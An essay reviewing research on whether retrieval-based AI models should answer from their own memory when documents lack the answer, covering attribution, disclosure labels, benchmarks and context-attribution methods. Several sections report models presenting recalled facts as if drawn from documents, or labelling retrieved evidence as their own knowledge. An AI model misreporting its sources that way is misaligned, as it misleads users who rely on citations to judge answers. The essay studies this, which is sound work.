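*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that even an ideal language model produces propositions and never observations, so a better model adds no evidence unless someone has observed something new. This seems too strong. If a model is right 99 times in 100 on some type of question, its answer to such a question is evidence, much as a knowledgeable colleague's word would be.

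A better reply is that an operator rarely knows which type of question the model is facing. Llama-2-13B could fill far more of the gaps that retrieval left in TriviaQA than in Natural Questions, and nobody can measure this on a company's files without first writing down the answers. It is easier to test whether the evidence supports an answer. Bronder's checking program looked only at the visible table, tried each possible value in the gap, and flagged any definite answer that depended on the missing value. It then fetched that value. This corrected all 10 wrong answers and left the 11 right ones in place, now with supporting evidence. A rule that caught only wrong answers would have needed the true answers in advance. In this version of the argument, a model that gives an unsupported "Cincinnati" should search again and refuse only if the search fails.

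### Checking

A user can check a supported answer by reading the passage behind it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google call a statement s *attributable* to a source P if an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". "According to the page, the director of *Jaws* was born in Cincinnati" fails if the page doesn't support it. If a document gives only 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, a reply of "late 1904" also fails, and one unsupported part makes the whole reply fail.

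Rashkin and colleagues present attribution as one measure to use alongside others, and do not claim that a true but unattributable statement is worthless. They tell their raters to ignore whether the source is correct, so a page with the wrong birthplace would pass, as it does under the definition of sufficient context. A user who checked the answer against that page would become more confident in an error. Rashkin and colleagues respond that someone should judge the quality of sources separately. Three of the group, Dipanjan Das, Slav Petrov and Gaurav Singh Tomar, later contributed to FACTS Grounding, which, according to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), is meant to test whether long answers stay accurate to a supplied document.

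Users can also sometimes verify an unsupported claim themselves. Anyone can look up Spielberg's birthplace in a few seconds. But they can't quickly check the claim in the same window, and this matters more when there is nowhere else to look. An employee who doubts "25 days" has to ask the personnel department, which the assistant was supposed to make unnecessary.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that checking is hardest in fields like law and medicine, where the documents are complex and misplaced trust can do serious harm. They therefore hold that a supported answer can still fail if the model did not draw it from the page it cites. If a model answers from memory and then cites a page that happens to agree, the citation is correct but the answer is "right for the wrong reason", and a reader who checks the page will not notice.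 Evidence from lawyers or clinicians on how they check answers would strengthen the argument, since some may only need a passage they can read and judge for themselves.

The strictest reading of the rule is hard to apply when a statement depends on common knowledge, as Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge. One of their examples gives the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes adds these correctly, but whether it is attributable is less clear, because a reader must know that these three films make up the trilogy. They note that such background knowledge may vary from person to person. A second example requires the reader to infer that "his album" refers to George Harrison.

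Strict support doesn't forbid all outside knowledge, so somebody has to decide how much to allow. The definition gives that decision to a "generic hearer" with a chosen level of confidence. Rashkin and colleagues had five trained raters judge each example, told them to assume nothing beyond the text, and took the majority's answer. The researchers accept that culture and expertise will influence these judgements. FACTS Grounding mostly avoids the problem by leaving out requests that need expert knowledge or mathematical and logical reasoning.

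A defender of strictness could distinguish knowledge needed to read a passage from knowledge that adds a fact to it. Knowing that "his" means Harrison's is the first kind. Turning "the statutory minimum" into "28 days" requires the second, so a strict assistant would quote the handbook's phrase and look for a document on the law. The *Lord of the Rings* example is hard to place in either category. Two strict assistants could therefore reasonably treat the same answer differently, but this doesn't defeat the view, because the definition of sufficient context has the same unclear boundary and people use it anyway.

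### Age

Facts can change after a model is trained, leaving its memory out of date. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) list outdated knowledge first among the reasons that memory makes models unreliable, followed by knowledge that is incomplete or conflicts with the supplied text. If a firm raised its allowance from 25 days to 28 after a public copy of its handbook had entered the training data, a model could recall the old figure perfectly and still be wrong. The model's confidence might not reveal the error, since it can be high for a fact that is no longer true.

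The argument covers only facts that change, and Spielberg's birthplace won't. Documents also go out of date, and a search over a firm's files may well return an old handbook. Defenders of the strict view reply that documents are easier to manage. A page usually carries a date that the user can see, and the firm can delete the old handbook today, but it can't easily remove the old figure from the weights of a model that another company trained.

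Cohen and colleagues tried to remove the memory itself. They trained pairs of small models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with the names of people, places and other entities replaced by placeholders. The models trained with placeholders could recall almost nothing without retrieved passages. But when given passages retrieved from Wikipedia in a test on Natural Questions, one such model scored 44.9% and abstained on 19% of questions, while its ordinary counterpart scored 35.7% and abstained on 11%.

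This is decent evidence that a model can read well without remembering much, which counters the worry that grounding and general ability must trade off. It is weaker evidence about the age of facts, because the comparison removes both current and outdated ones. The models in this test also had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the ordinary twin probably had little useful memory to lose, while a frontier model would lose far more.

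### Measurement

The last argument concerns what developers can see. An accuracy score gives the same credit to a right answer from the documents and a right answer from memory, so a developer who watches only accuracy will not notice the habit, and may reward it. Song and colleagues call one form of this *recall gamification*. Suppose a question asks for four films, and the documents name two of them. A model that keeps to the documents can name at most half, while a model that also uses its memory can name all four. In general, if A_G is the set of claims in the reference answer and A_D is the set of claims that the documents contain, the obedient model's score can't exceed

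|A_G ∩ A_D| / |A_G|,

while the other model's can reach 1. Their correction counts only the claims that the documents contain. Both models can then reach 1, and a separate score covers whether the model refuses the questions that the documents don't answer at all.

They also measured how often models correctly answered the questions that the documents did not cover, and GPT-4 did so more often than the open models they tested. They point out that this measure misses some cases, because a model can also answer from memory when the document contains the answer.

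The premise is plainly true of a single accuracy score, but it is less clear that it supports the conclusion, because a benchmark can measure unsupported answers without penalising them. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that keep written records of their work with a user, reports an *ungrounded-correct rate*, the share of right answers that the supplied records don't support. It gives those answers full credit and gives refusals none. Buyers can use the rate or ignore it, depending on whether they care about strict support.

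Song and colleagues use "trustworthiness" and "groundedness" interchangeably, but only for systems that must answer entirely from documents, where equating the two is reasonable. Outside that setting, a low score on their combined measure, Trust-Score, can mean that a model relied on its memory, and it doesn't show that the answers were wrong.

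## The view that memory may be used if the answer says so

A third group accepts answers from memory but objects when a model presents a recalled fact as something it read. Wallat and colleagues write that a model answering from memory should "either cite itself or just omit a citation".

Under this rule, a reply to the *Jaws* question might read: "The page names Steven Spielberg as the director of *Jaws* but doesn't give his birthplace. From memory, he was born in Cincinnati." The user gets the city and can see which part of the answer the page supports. For the question about leave, the reply might be: "The page explains how to request leave but doesn't give the number of days. Many employers offer about 25, but I have no figure for this firm." An employee is much less likely to take that 25 for the firm's policy, so the reply mostly addresses Do Rosario and his colleagues' complaint that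 answers take on the authority of the documents. It still technically breaks the agreement they describe, under which the assistant should have stopped after the first sentence.

### Forms of disclosure

Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) presented an early version of this view in *DisentQA*. They trained a model to answer every question twice, once from the supplied passage and once from memory, so that a system could tell the user whether the two answers agree. If the passage lacks the answer, the model should give "unanswerable" as the passage answer and still answer from memory.

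They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model on Natural Questions to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. The training data had four kinds of passage: the original, a copy with a false answer swapped in (such as Brazil for Ukraine), an empty one and a random one. The target for the memory answer was always the original answer, to teach the model that only the passage answer should change with the passage. After training on all four kinds, the model marked the passage answer unanswerable for 99.5% of random passages. Without the swapped passages in training, it did so for only 35.6%. For the rest, it gave the same text for both answers, usually by copying its memory answer. Its output therefore presented facts as coming from a passage that didn't contain them, which is the practice that supporters of the disclosure view object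 to.

Even the best version did not fully separate memory answers from passage answers. One altered passage named Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud as the founder of psychoanalysis, and the model gave Remak as both its passage answer and its memory answer. With no passage, 31.1% of its memory answers were right, but this fell to 7.4% on questions whose answers had not appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model was often repeating answers from its training. Neeman and colleagues also acknowledge that random passages are easy to dismiss and that a harder test would use passages that look relevant but lack the answer, like the *Jaws* page.

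Later work moved from specially trained models to general ones. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) proposes that when a model's memory and a document contradict each other, the model should give an answer from each. The models it tested were good at noticing a conflict but struggled to produce the two answers. When the context is merely insufficient, the model has only one answer to give, which is presumably easier.

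Source labels on individual claims suit the *Jaws* question better than two parallel answers, because one hop comes from the page and the other from memory. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to attach a reference to each part of its answer. The reference is either a word-for-word extract from a document or a passage the model writes from memory, with a score for how likely that passage is to be true. The model should refuse only if neither source can answer the question.

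A recalled passage gives the user no source to look up. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) trains a model to give the titles of the training documents that its statements come from, without any search. The model can produce only titles that exist in the training collection, so it cannot invent a title, but it can still choose the wrong one.

Labels also need to distinguish recall from inference and guesswork, since "from memory, 25 days" would be a false label if the model had never seen the firm's figure. *MemStrata* (2026), a system for answering questions about past conversations, addresses this in its instruction for questions that need general knowledge. The model may combine that knowledge with the conversation, but it must distinguish inferences from explicit facts, take personal facts only from the conversation, and say when a necessary fact is missing.

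The simplest form is a general notice, such as "The documents don't answer this question, so the following comes from general knowledge." A sufficiency rater like the one Joren and colleagues built can trigger it, so the system doesn't have to rely on the model to report where its answer came from. But the notice applies to the whole answer, so on the *Jaws* question it would hide the fact that the page confirms the director.

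### Whether models label correctly

Shen and colleagues ran the most direct test of claim-by-claim labels. They combined three sets of hard questions, supplied five documents with each question, and kept about 500 questions for testing. For some of these, no document contained the answer, but the model had answered correctly from memory at least once in several attempts. The researchers prompted the model to review the documents, state what it knew, and then answer with references. They used an entailment model to check whether each reference supported its sentence.

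The table gives results for those questions. The last column also counts sentences with no reference, which lower the score.

| Model | Correct answers | Document extract supports its sentence | Recalled passage supports its sentence | Sentences with a supporting reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 44.0% | 69.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3% | 36.9% | 50.3% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57.3% | 46.2% | 81.9% | 51.6% |
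| Llama-3.1-70B, after training | 75.6% | 62.0% | 89.8% | 75.7% |

When GPT-4o credited a sentence to a document, the extract failed to support the sentence more than half the time, even though the prompt let the model credit memory instead. Some of these failures come from careless citing or a strict entailment test. Even when a document contained the answer, GPT-4o's extracts supported their sentences only 63% of the time if the model also had the answer in memory, and 41% if it didn't.

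The higher figures for recalled passages mean less than they seem to. The model writes both the passage and the sentence, so it is easy for them to agree, and agreement doesn't make either of them true. The confidence scores are a better guide to truth. Shen and colleagues sort the recalled passages into bins by stated confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |fact(B) − P(B)|,

where |B| is the number of passages in a bin, N is the total, P(B) is the average stated confidence in the bin, and fact(B) is the share of its passages that are entirely true. If a model states 90% confidence in ten passages and seven are true, the gap is 0.2. GPT-4o's average gap was 0.22, and the trained Llama's was 0.09. The training used about 1,000 examples, with confidence targets set by how consistently the model produced the right answer in repeated attempts.

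One of their other measures fits poorly with the disclosure view. They score how convincing each reference is, rewarding a formal and objective style, and they hide the names in it so that the judge can't use its own knowledge. A recalled passage can therefore score well by resembling an encyclopaedia entry, whether or not it is true. If a label is meant to warn readers that no document supports a statement, making the statement read like a document weakens the warning.

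Models also sometimes label retrieved evidence as their own knowledge. On questions where the model had shown no knowledge and a document held the answer, the two prompted Llama models presented a passage that supported the answer as their own knowledge in 11–14% of recalled references. Training cut this to 5% for the 8B model but only from 11% to 10.5% for the 70B one. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

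These errors support the objection that a label is worthless if the model misjudges where its answer came from. One reply is that models have some access to the source. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, found that a model's report of its source depends on traces left by producing the answer, though they kept only runs in which the model gave the expected report. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect source attribution in single trials but a different pattern after a delay.

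A better reply is that a program can detect insufficient context without relying on the model's account of where its answer came from. The program can compare each claim with the retrieved page and mark the unsupported ones "not in the documents". "Cincinnati" would get this mark whether the model recalled it, inferred it or guessed it. The program will make mistakes, but developers can measure them against human judgements. It is much harder to check a model's account of its own workings. The mark doesn't distinguish reliable recall from a guess, so it still needs a confidence score beside it.

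### Whether readers notice

Even an accurate label doesn't help readers who ignore it. None of the studies here showed readers a label marking a claim as coming from the model's memory, so the evidence comes from studies of citations, confidence colours and warnings about unsupported claims.

Citations can raise readers' trust in an answer even when they don't support it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants trusted answers more when citations were present, even random ones. They trusted answers less when they checked the citations, though people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger randomised experiment in which 4,927 participants, representative of American adults,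 read AI-generated search answers on topics such as vaccines and inflation. Broken, invented reference links raised trust about as much as valid ones.

These results weaken the case for simply omitting the citation when an answer comes from memory. Readers trust an answer without citations less, so the omission has some effect. But it can inform them only if the model actually leaves the citation out, and Wallat and colleagues found that a model trained to cite often cited documents that merely contained the right words.

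Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that marked text in which the model had high or low confidence, the closest thing in their experiment to a label. The highlighting lowered trust and willingness to share, whether it marked only low-confidence text or high-confidence text as well. Participants who saw it also clicked less and spent less time on the answers than those who saw plain AI answers, so it does not seem to have prompted them to check the answers.

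In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about unsupported claims on 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words written by a language model, once with an interface that broke answers into claims and flagged those the source papers didn't support, and once with ordinary source links. Trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but participants relied on the drafts about as much. Reliance, measured from 0 to 1, where 1 means no edits, was 0.73 with source links and 0.75 with the flags. Participants also rated the flagging interface as less usable.

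This study is the strongest evidence that labels can change opinions without changing behaviour, but it was small, its sessions were short and its interface was unfamiliar. It measured reliance by counting changed words regardless of their importance, so someone who corrected the one false figure in a draft would appear to have relied on the draft almost completely. It also tested editing, which takes more work than deciding whether to believe a single answer.

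Other designs did better. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) lets readers open a citation in steps, from the claim to the extract to the sources that the extract cites. In a lab study, participants revised AI-generated claims substantially better with it than with a tool for chatting with papers, with comparable effort. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), as Martin-Boyle and colleagues summarise it, found that verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. The defender of disclosure can reply that a label needs to be quick to read and placed where the reader already looks. The sentence "The page doesn't give his birthplace" meets both conditions better than a colour or a side panel. Nobody seems to have tested such a sentence against the alternatives.

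### The cost of a labelled mistake

The remaining objection is that a wrong answer is still wrong when it is labeled as coming from memory. If the answer "from memory, 25 days" is wrong, the label doesn't help an employee who reads it and books 25 days of leave. The objection is correct, so disclosure can't replace a decision about when to answer at all.

A label may still change that decision. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 if the reader acts on it and a wrong one costs λ, and that the label leads readers to act on a share r of right answers and a share w of wrong ones. If the answer has probability q of being right, showing it is worth

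q·r − (1 − q)·λ·w,

which is positive when q is above λw/(r + λw). Without a label, if readers act on everything, r and w are both 1 and this becomes the earlier threshold for memory fallback, which is 0.9 when λ is 9. If the label leads readers to act on 90% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones, the threshold falls to 0.75, and the system can usefully answer more questions. If the label puts readers off right and wrong answers equally, r equals w and the threshold stays at 0.9. The label would then only make each answer less useful.

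The value of disclosure therefore depends on whether it helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Li and Aral's highlighting experiment doesn't settle this, because it measured trust in general. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. In its crowdsourced experiments on claims about data, citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate, compared with no explanation. But those citations led to analytic steps that readers could inspect, and a label that attributes a claim to memory has no such steps behind it. Readers can judge the claim only by the stated confidence, their own knowledge or a search elsewhere. They can easily check Spielberg's birthplace this way, but a firm's leave policy is hard to check, so for the policy the safer reply leaves out the number.

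### Where the three views part

- How often memory is right. Defenders of memory need recall to be right often enough to outweigh its errors, and defenders of strict grounding doubt that an operator can know this for its own files. Disclosure doesn't avoid the question, because a label doesn't correct a wrong answer.
- Whether anyone can know the source. A label reading "from memory" claims something about how the model produced the answer. Defenders of memory can ignore the source, and most defenders of strict grounding need to know only whether the page supports the answer.
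- Whether citations show the source. Disclosure by omitting a citation works only if models don't attach citations to recalled facts.
- How to treat partial evidence. Given the *Jaws* page, one side would let the model fill in the birthplace, another would have it search again or refuse, and the third would let it answer and mark the missing hop.
- What to score as failure. Candidates are wrong answers only, all unsupported answers, or unsupported answers that the model presents as if they came from the documents.

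## How often memory is right when retrieval fails

Closed-book tests can partly show whether a model's memory is right often enough to use. A common one is SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short questions on subjects such as politics, science, art and sport, each with a single checked answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports nearly perfect scores for models that can use tools, so the test measures memory only when models work without them.

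Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind, 2025). Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, scored 70.2%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model. Everyday questions should be easier, because Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page says that the original questions had to be difficult for GPT-4 and that a later filter favoured some that newer models also found hard.

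A model's percentage of right answers also depends on both what it can recall and how willing it is to answer. When Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, asked the bare questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for errors, and refusals fell from 15% on average to under 1%. This makes the comparison of memory fairer, but someone deciding whether to allow memory fallback needs to know how often the model is right when it chooses to answer.

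Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, another closed-book test, can be used to estimate this. It covers fields such as law, health, business and software, and its net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, although the new version had dropped questions that had become too easy.

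Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so it must be wrong on about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers on 11% of the questions that it doesn't get right. If a is the share it gets right, then

a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54,

which makes a about 59% and the share of wrong answers about 5%. Leaving aside partial answers, Fable 5.1 is right about three times in four when it answers, and Gemini 4 Carbon about 93% of the time. The model with the lower accuracy is therefore the safer one to let answer from memory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between two of its own models. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones, for about the same net score.

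### Widely known and obscure facts

In studies from 2022 and 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of training documents that mention the entity in question, and Mallen and colleagues found that memory was reliable only for popular entities. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) summarise and extend both results in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50. A program then checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier against online databases.

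For 16 of the models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (weights), they fitted

quality = σ(α·log₁₀ P + β·log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The formula explains about 60% of the variation in quality. On a straight-line version, ten times as many publications adds about 0.08 to a score that runs from 0 to 1. References are an unusually demanding kind of fact, with several details to get right at once, but the pattern is the one that the earlier studies found.

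*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, measuring separately whether a model had stored a fact and whether it could recall it. To test storage, the researchers showed the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to supply the rest or answer a question about the fact. A fact counted as recalled only if, without that text, the model correctly answered each of four questions in more than half of its gradable attempts. Two questions followed the article's direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?).

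Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones, or about 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of all the rare ones. The largest models therefore still recall popular facts more often than rare ones, but the explanation has changed. Earlier researchers usually attributed the failures to facts the model had never stored, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the rare facts and often couldn't recall them.

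Letting a model reason before it answers narrows the gap. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 95.9% of the popular facts it had stored and 83.4% of the rare ones. Across the models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) isolates the same effect by switching reasoning on and off within a single model. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money or time therefore loses some of the facts the model could otherwise recall.

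The "rare" facts in Calderon and colleagues' sample come from Wikipedia's least-viewed pages, so they are still fairly prominent compared with facts about a firm's suppliers or a small town's by-laws. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests obscure facts on which sources give more than one account. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters recalled every account for 5.48% of the facts on average, and the best open model with over a trillion parameters did so for 52.38%. Even the strongest models often recalled one account and missed the others. A grader with one reference answer might well mark such a reply as right, although it doesn't tell the user that the point is disputed.

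### Changed facts and private facts

There is much less evidence about facts that change. Calderon and colleagues left them out because they needed answers that stay true. Memory can't cover what happens after training, so a model is already missing recent facts when it is released. Anthropic says the knowledge of Claude Fable 5.1 ends in June 2026, and it released the model on 1 September.

Facts that changed shortly before that date are a harder case. If a company has just replaced its chief executive, the old name may appear in years of training text and the new one in only a few weeks of it. Since models recall a fact better the more often it appears in training, they should often give the old name, although none of these studies measured this. A closed-book score on settled facts would then overestimate accuracy on questions whose answers have changed.

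A language model has no memory of private facts, such as the firm's leave allowance, and none of these studies tested how often it guesses them correctly.

### Why closed-book scores may not carry over

A model's closed-book accuracy may overestimate or underestimate how often it answers correctly when given unhelpful text. Retrieval probably fails more often on obscure subjects, where memory is also weakest, so an average over all questions would overestimate accuracy on the questions where retrieval fails. The text can also change what the model recalls. The models Calderon and colleagues tested could complete many facts from the surrounding article that they couldn't produce from a bare question, so a page about Spielberg might help a model remember where he was born. Text can also mislead, as when the page about an actor called Jason led Llama-2-13B away from the right name. In the earlier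 results, documents also made Gemini 1.5 Pro more willing to answer and Qwen-2.5-7B less willing. It is safer to measure accuracy after failed retrieval directly, as *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024) does with its *parametric answer rate*, the share of right answers on questions where none of the top five documents contains the answer.

### The knowledge-gap study

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires made the same kind of measurement on commercial products in August 2026. They collected one web document for each of the 1,000 SimpleQA Verified questions and found that 18 of the documents didn't contain the answer. They kept those 18 questions as *knowledge-gap canaries*, questions where any definite answer shows that the product went beyond its documents.

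Three products were loaded with the same 1,000 documents. OpenAI's used GPT-5.4, Google's used Gemini 3 Flash, and CustomGPT.ai's used Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 with no documents served as a baseline. Each system answered every question three times, so each product gave 54 answers to the canaries. Three models from different companies graded the answers without being told which system had written them, and all three agreed on 98.9% of the gradings.

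| Product | Canaries answered, of 54 | 95% interval | Right answers among these | Accuracy over all attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 (22.2%) | 13.2–34.9% | 6 of 12 | 98.0% |
| Google | 53 (98.1%) | 90.2–99.7% | 33 of 53 | 97.0% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 (16.7%) | 9.0–28.7% | 6 of 9 | 97.5% |

The last two columns matter most, because a buyer who saw only the 97–98% figure would not know that just 45 of 74 answers (61%) were right when the information was outside the documents. Google's product gave 70 wrong answers in nearly 3,000 attempts at the covered questions and 20 wrong answers in 53 attempts at the canaries. The 18 canaries made up under 2% of the test but accounted for more than a fifth of the product's errors.

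In the baseline without documents, GPT-5.4 got 28.6% of the questions right and declined 16.0%, so it was right on 34.0% of its attempts. The researchers had turned its reasoning off, and Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that it would have recalled more with reasoning on. OpenAI's product, which uses the same model, was right on half of the canaries it attempted. However, the 12 answers came from only about four questions, too few to show that the documents helped or that the product had picked the questions it knew.

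The study gives good evidence that Google's product answered the canaries far more often than the other two. It can't show whether CustomGPT.ai's product was more careful than OpenAI's, because the difference is only three questions against four. The printed intervals are too narrow because they treat 54 attempts as separate trials, when the same 18 questions were each asked three times. The researchers also didn't plan the canaries, which are whatever the collection process happened to miss, so they may not resemble the gaps in a company's files.

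The prompts also differed. OpenAI's and Google's products received an instruction to answer from the documents, with wording for declining. CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept such a message with each request, so its product never received the instruction, yet it declined most often. Do Rosario and his colleagues argue that this put their own employer's product at a disadvantage. That is reasonable for the missing instruction alone, but the platform also has built-in settings, and the study didn't separate their effect from the model's behaviour. The researchers published their logs and grades for others to check, and their product didn't come first on their main score.

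### When an answer from memory pays

Whether 61% is good enough depends on how bad a mistake is. If a wrong answer loses k times as many points as a right one gains, Pham Van and Tran's scoring implies that a model should answer when its chance of being right is at least k/(k + 1). The rule comes from earlier work by Kalai and colleagues, according to do Rosario and his colleagues, who set k at 4. A product should then answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right.

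Solving for k instead gives k ≤ p/(1 − p), where the right-hand side is the number of right answers for each wrong one. Operators can calculate this ratio directly from a set of graded answers. The three products gave 45 right answers and 29 wrong ones to the canaries, so memory fallback broke even at k = 45/29, or about 1.55. At k = 1, the answers scored 45 − 29 = 16 points more than refusing every time. At k = 4, they scored 45 − 116 = −71 points.

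These figures are rough. If all 74 answers were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 71%, which puts the break-even point between about 1 and 2.5. But the answers come from only 18 questions, and a more cautious calculation that treats them as 18 answers widens the range to 38–79%. The top of that range is just below the 80% needed at k = 4, so the conclusion that fallback fails there still holds, but only narrowly. Gemini 3 Flash, with its reasoning set to the minimum, also supplied 53 of the 74 answers, so the pooled figure mostly reflects that model and setting.

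The main score in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* can't show whether answering from memory is worthwhile, because it deducts 4 points for any answer to a canary, right or wrong. On this score, Google's product falls from second place at k = 1 to last of the three at k = 9. Counting its 33 right answers to canaries as right would raise its score at k = 4 from 0.793 to about 0.848, still behind OpenAI's product.

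The closed-book scores give very different break-even points. GPT-5.4 without documents is right on 34% of its attempts and breaks even at about k = 0.5, so its answers are worth having only if the penalty for a mistake is less than about half the reward for a right answer. Fable 5.1's results on AA-Omniscience imply a break-even near 3, and Gemini 4 Carbon's near 13. These numbers can't be used to rank the three models, because the questions differ and the GPT-5.4 test had reasoning turned off. They suggest that fallback can be worthwhile for a model that declines readily, even at penalties where the pooled products lose, provided the model stays as selective when given half-relevant pages.

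The rule applies to each answer separately, so a good average doesn't justify answering every question. A system could answer the *Jaws* question at almost any k, because a model that has stored such a famous fact is nearly always right about it. For the question about leave, suppose that 30% of similar employers give 25 days. A guess of 25 then breaks even at k = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. For an employee about to book a holiday, k is surely higher than that.

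## Finding the source of an answer by changing the context

The canary questions were unusual because the documents plainly lacked the answer. Usually the retrieved context contains something useful, and a right answer could have come from the documents, from memory or from both. One way to find the source is to change the context and see whether the answer changes. Anyone who can rerun the model can do this without looking inside it, though some versions also need the probabilities it assigns to words.

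### Asking without documents

The simplest change is to take all the documents away. If the model still answers "Cincinnati", its memory was enough to produce the answer.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, ran this comparison on samples of 70 to 100 questions from three multi-hop benchmarks. They call a model's accuracy without documents (closed-book accuracy) the benchmark's *leakage error*. It ranged from 31% to 82% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. (The paper's text gives 78% as the top of the range, but that is the three-model average on one benchmark, QASC.) Claude answered 82% of the QASC questions correctly closed-book and 99% with exactly the right documents, so the documents added only 17 points, however often the model read them.

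The comparison shows how many right answers the documents added across a whole system, but it is much weaker evidence about the source of a single answer. A right closed-book answer shows that the model could have answered from memory, not that it did so when it had the page. The model may also have the fact in memory even if its closed-book answer is wrong or it abstains, because models sometimes know facts that they don't give when asked the question alone.

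### Removing one document

A finer test removes one document and keeps the rest. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the *leave-one-out* score of a source sᵢ, which can be a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document, as

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ),

where R is the model's original response, Q the question and C the context. The score is high when the response becomes much less likely without the source.

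Suppose a firm's handbook lists 25 days of leave, and the model answers "25 days" with a probability of 0.98 with the handbook page in its context and 0.05 without it. (The probabilities here and below are invented.) The page's score is log(0.98/0.05), or about 3. A page about parking scores about 0, because removing it barely changes the probability.

Suppose that a staff memo also gives 25 days. With either document alone, the probability is 0.97, so removing one barely changes it and each scores only 0.01. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness using a question about the release date of a television series, when two texts in the context each give the date.

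The *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, repairs this case by averaging a document's effect over every order in which the documents could be added. If the handbook comes first, it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.97. If it comes after the memo, it raises it from 0.97 to 0.98. Its Shapley value is therefore

½ × [(0.97 − 0.05) + (0.98 − 0.97)] = 0.465,

and the memo gets the same. The two values add up to 0.93, the whole effect of the context. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of documents, so in practice researchers sample some of the orders.

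### Scoring every part of the context

Methods that assign such scores automatically are called *context attribution* methods. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *contributive* attribution, which finds the sources that caused a statement, from *corroborative* attribution, which finds sources that support it.

ContextCite splits the context into sentences and makes a set of reduced contexts, keeping or dropping each sentence with equal probability. For each reduced context, it records how likely the model is to give the original response. It then fits a simple formula that predicts this likelihood (on a logit scale) by adding up one weight for each sentence present. LASSO, the fitting procedure, pushes most of the weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The remaining weights are the scores. In one example, 32 reduced contexts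 were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

On a multi-hop question, the scores can show where each hop came from. Asked which artist had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, Llama-3-70B answered Steven Wilson. The text giving September 2011 as the date of his album *Grace for Drowning* had the highest score (7.96), and the text listing King Crimson among the bands he had worked with had the second highest (5.17).

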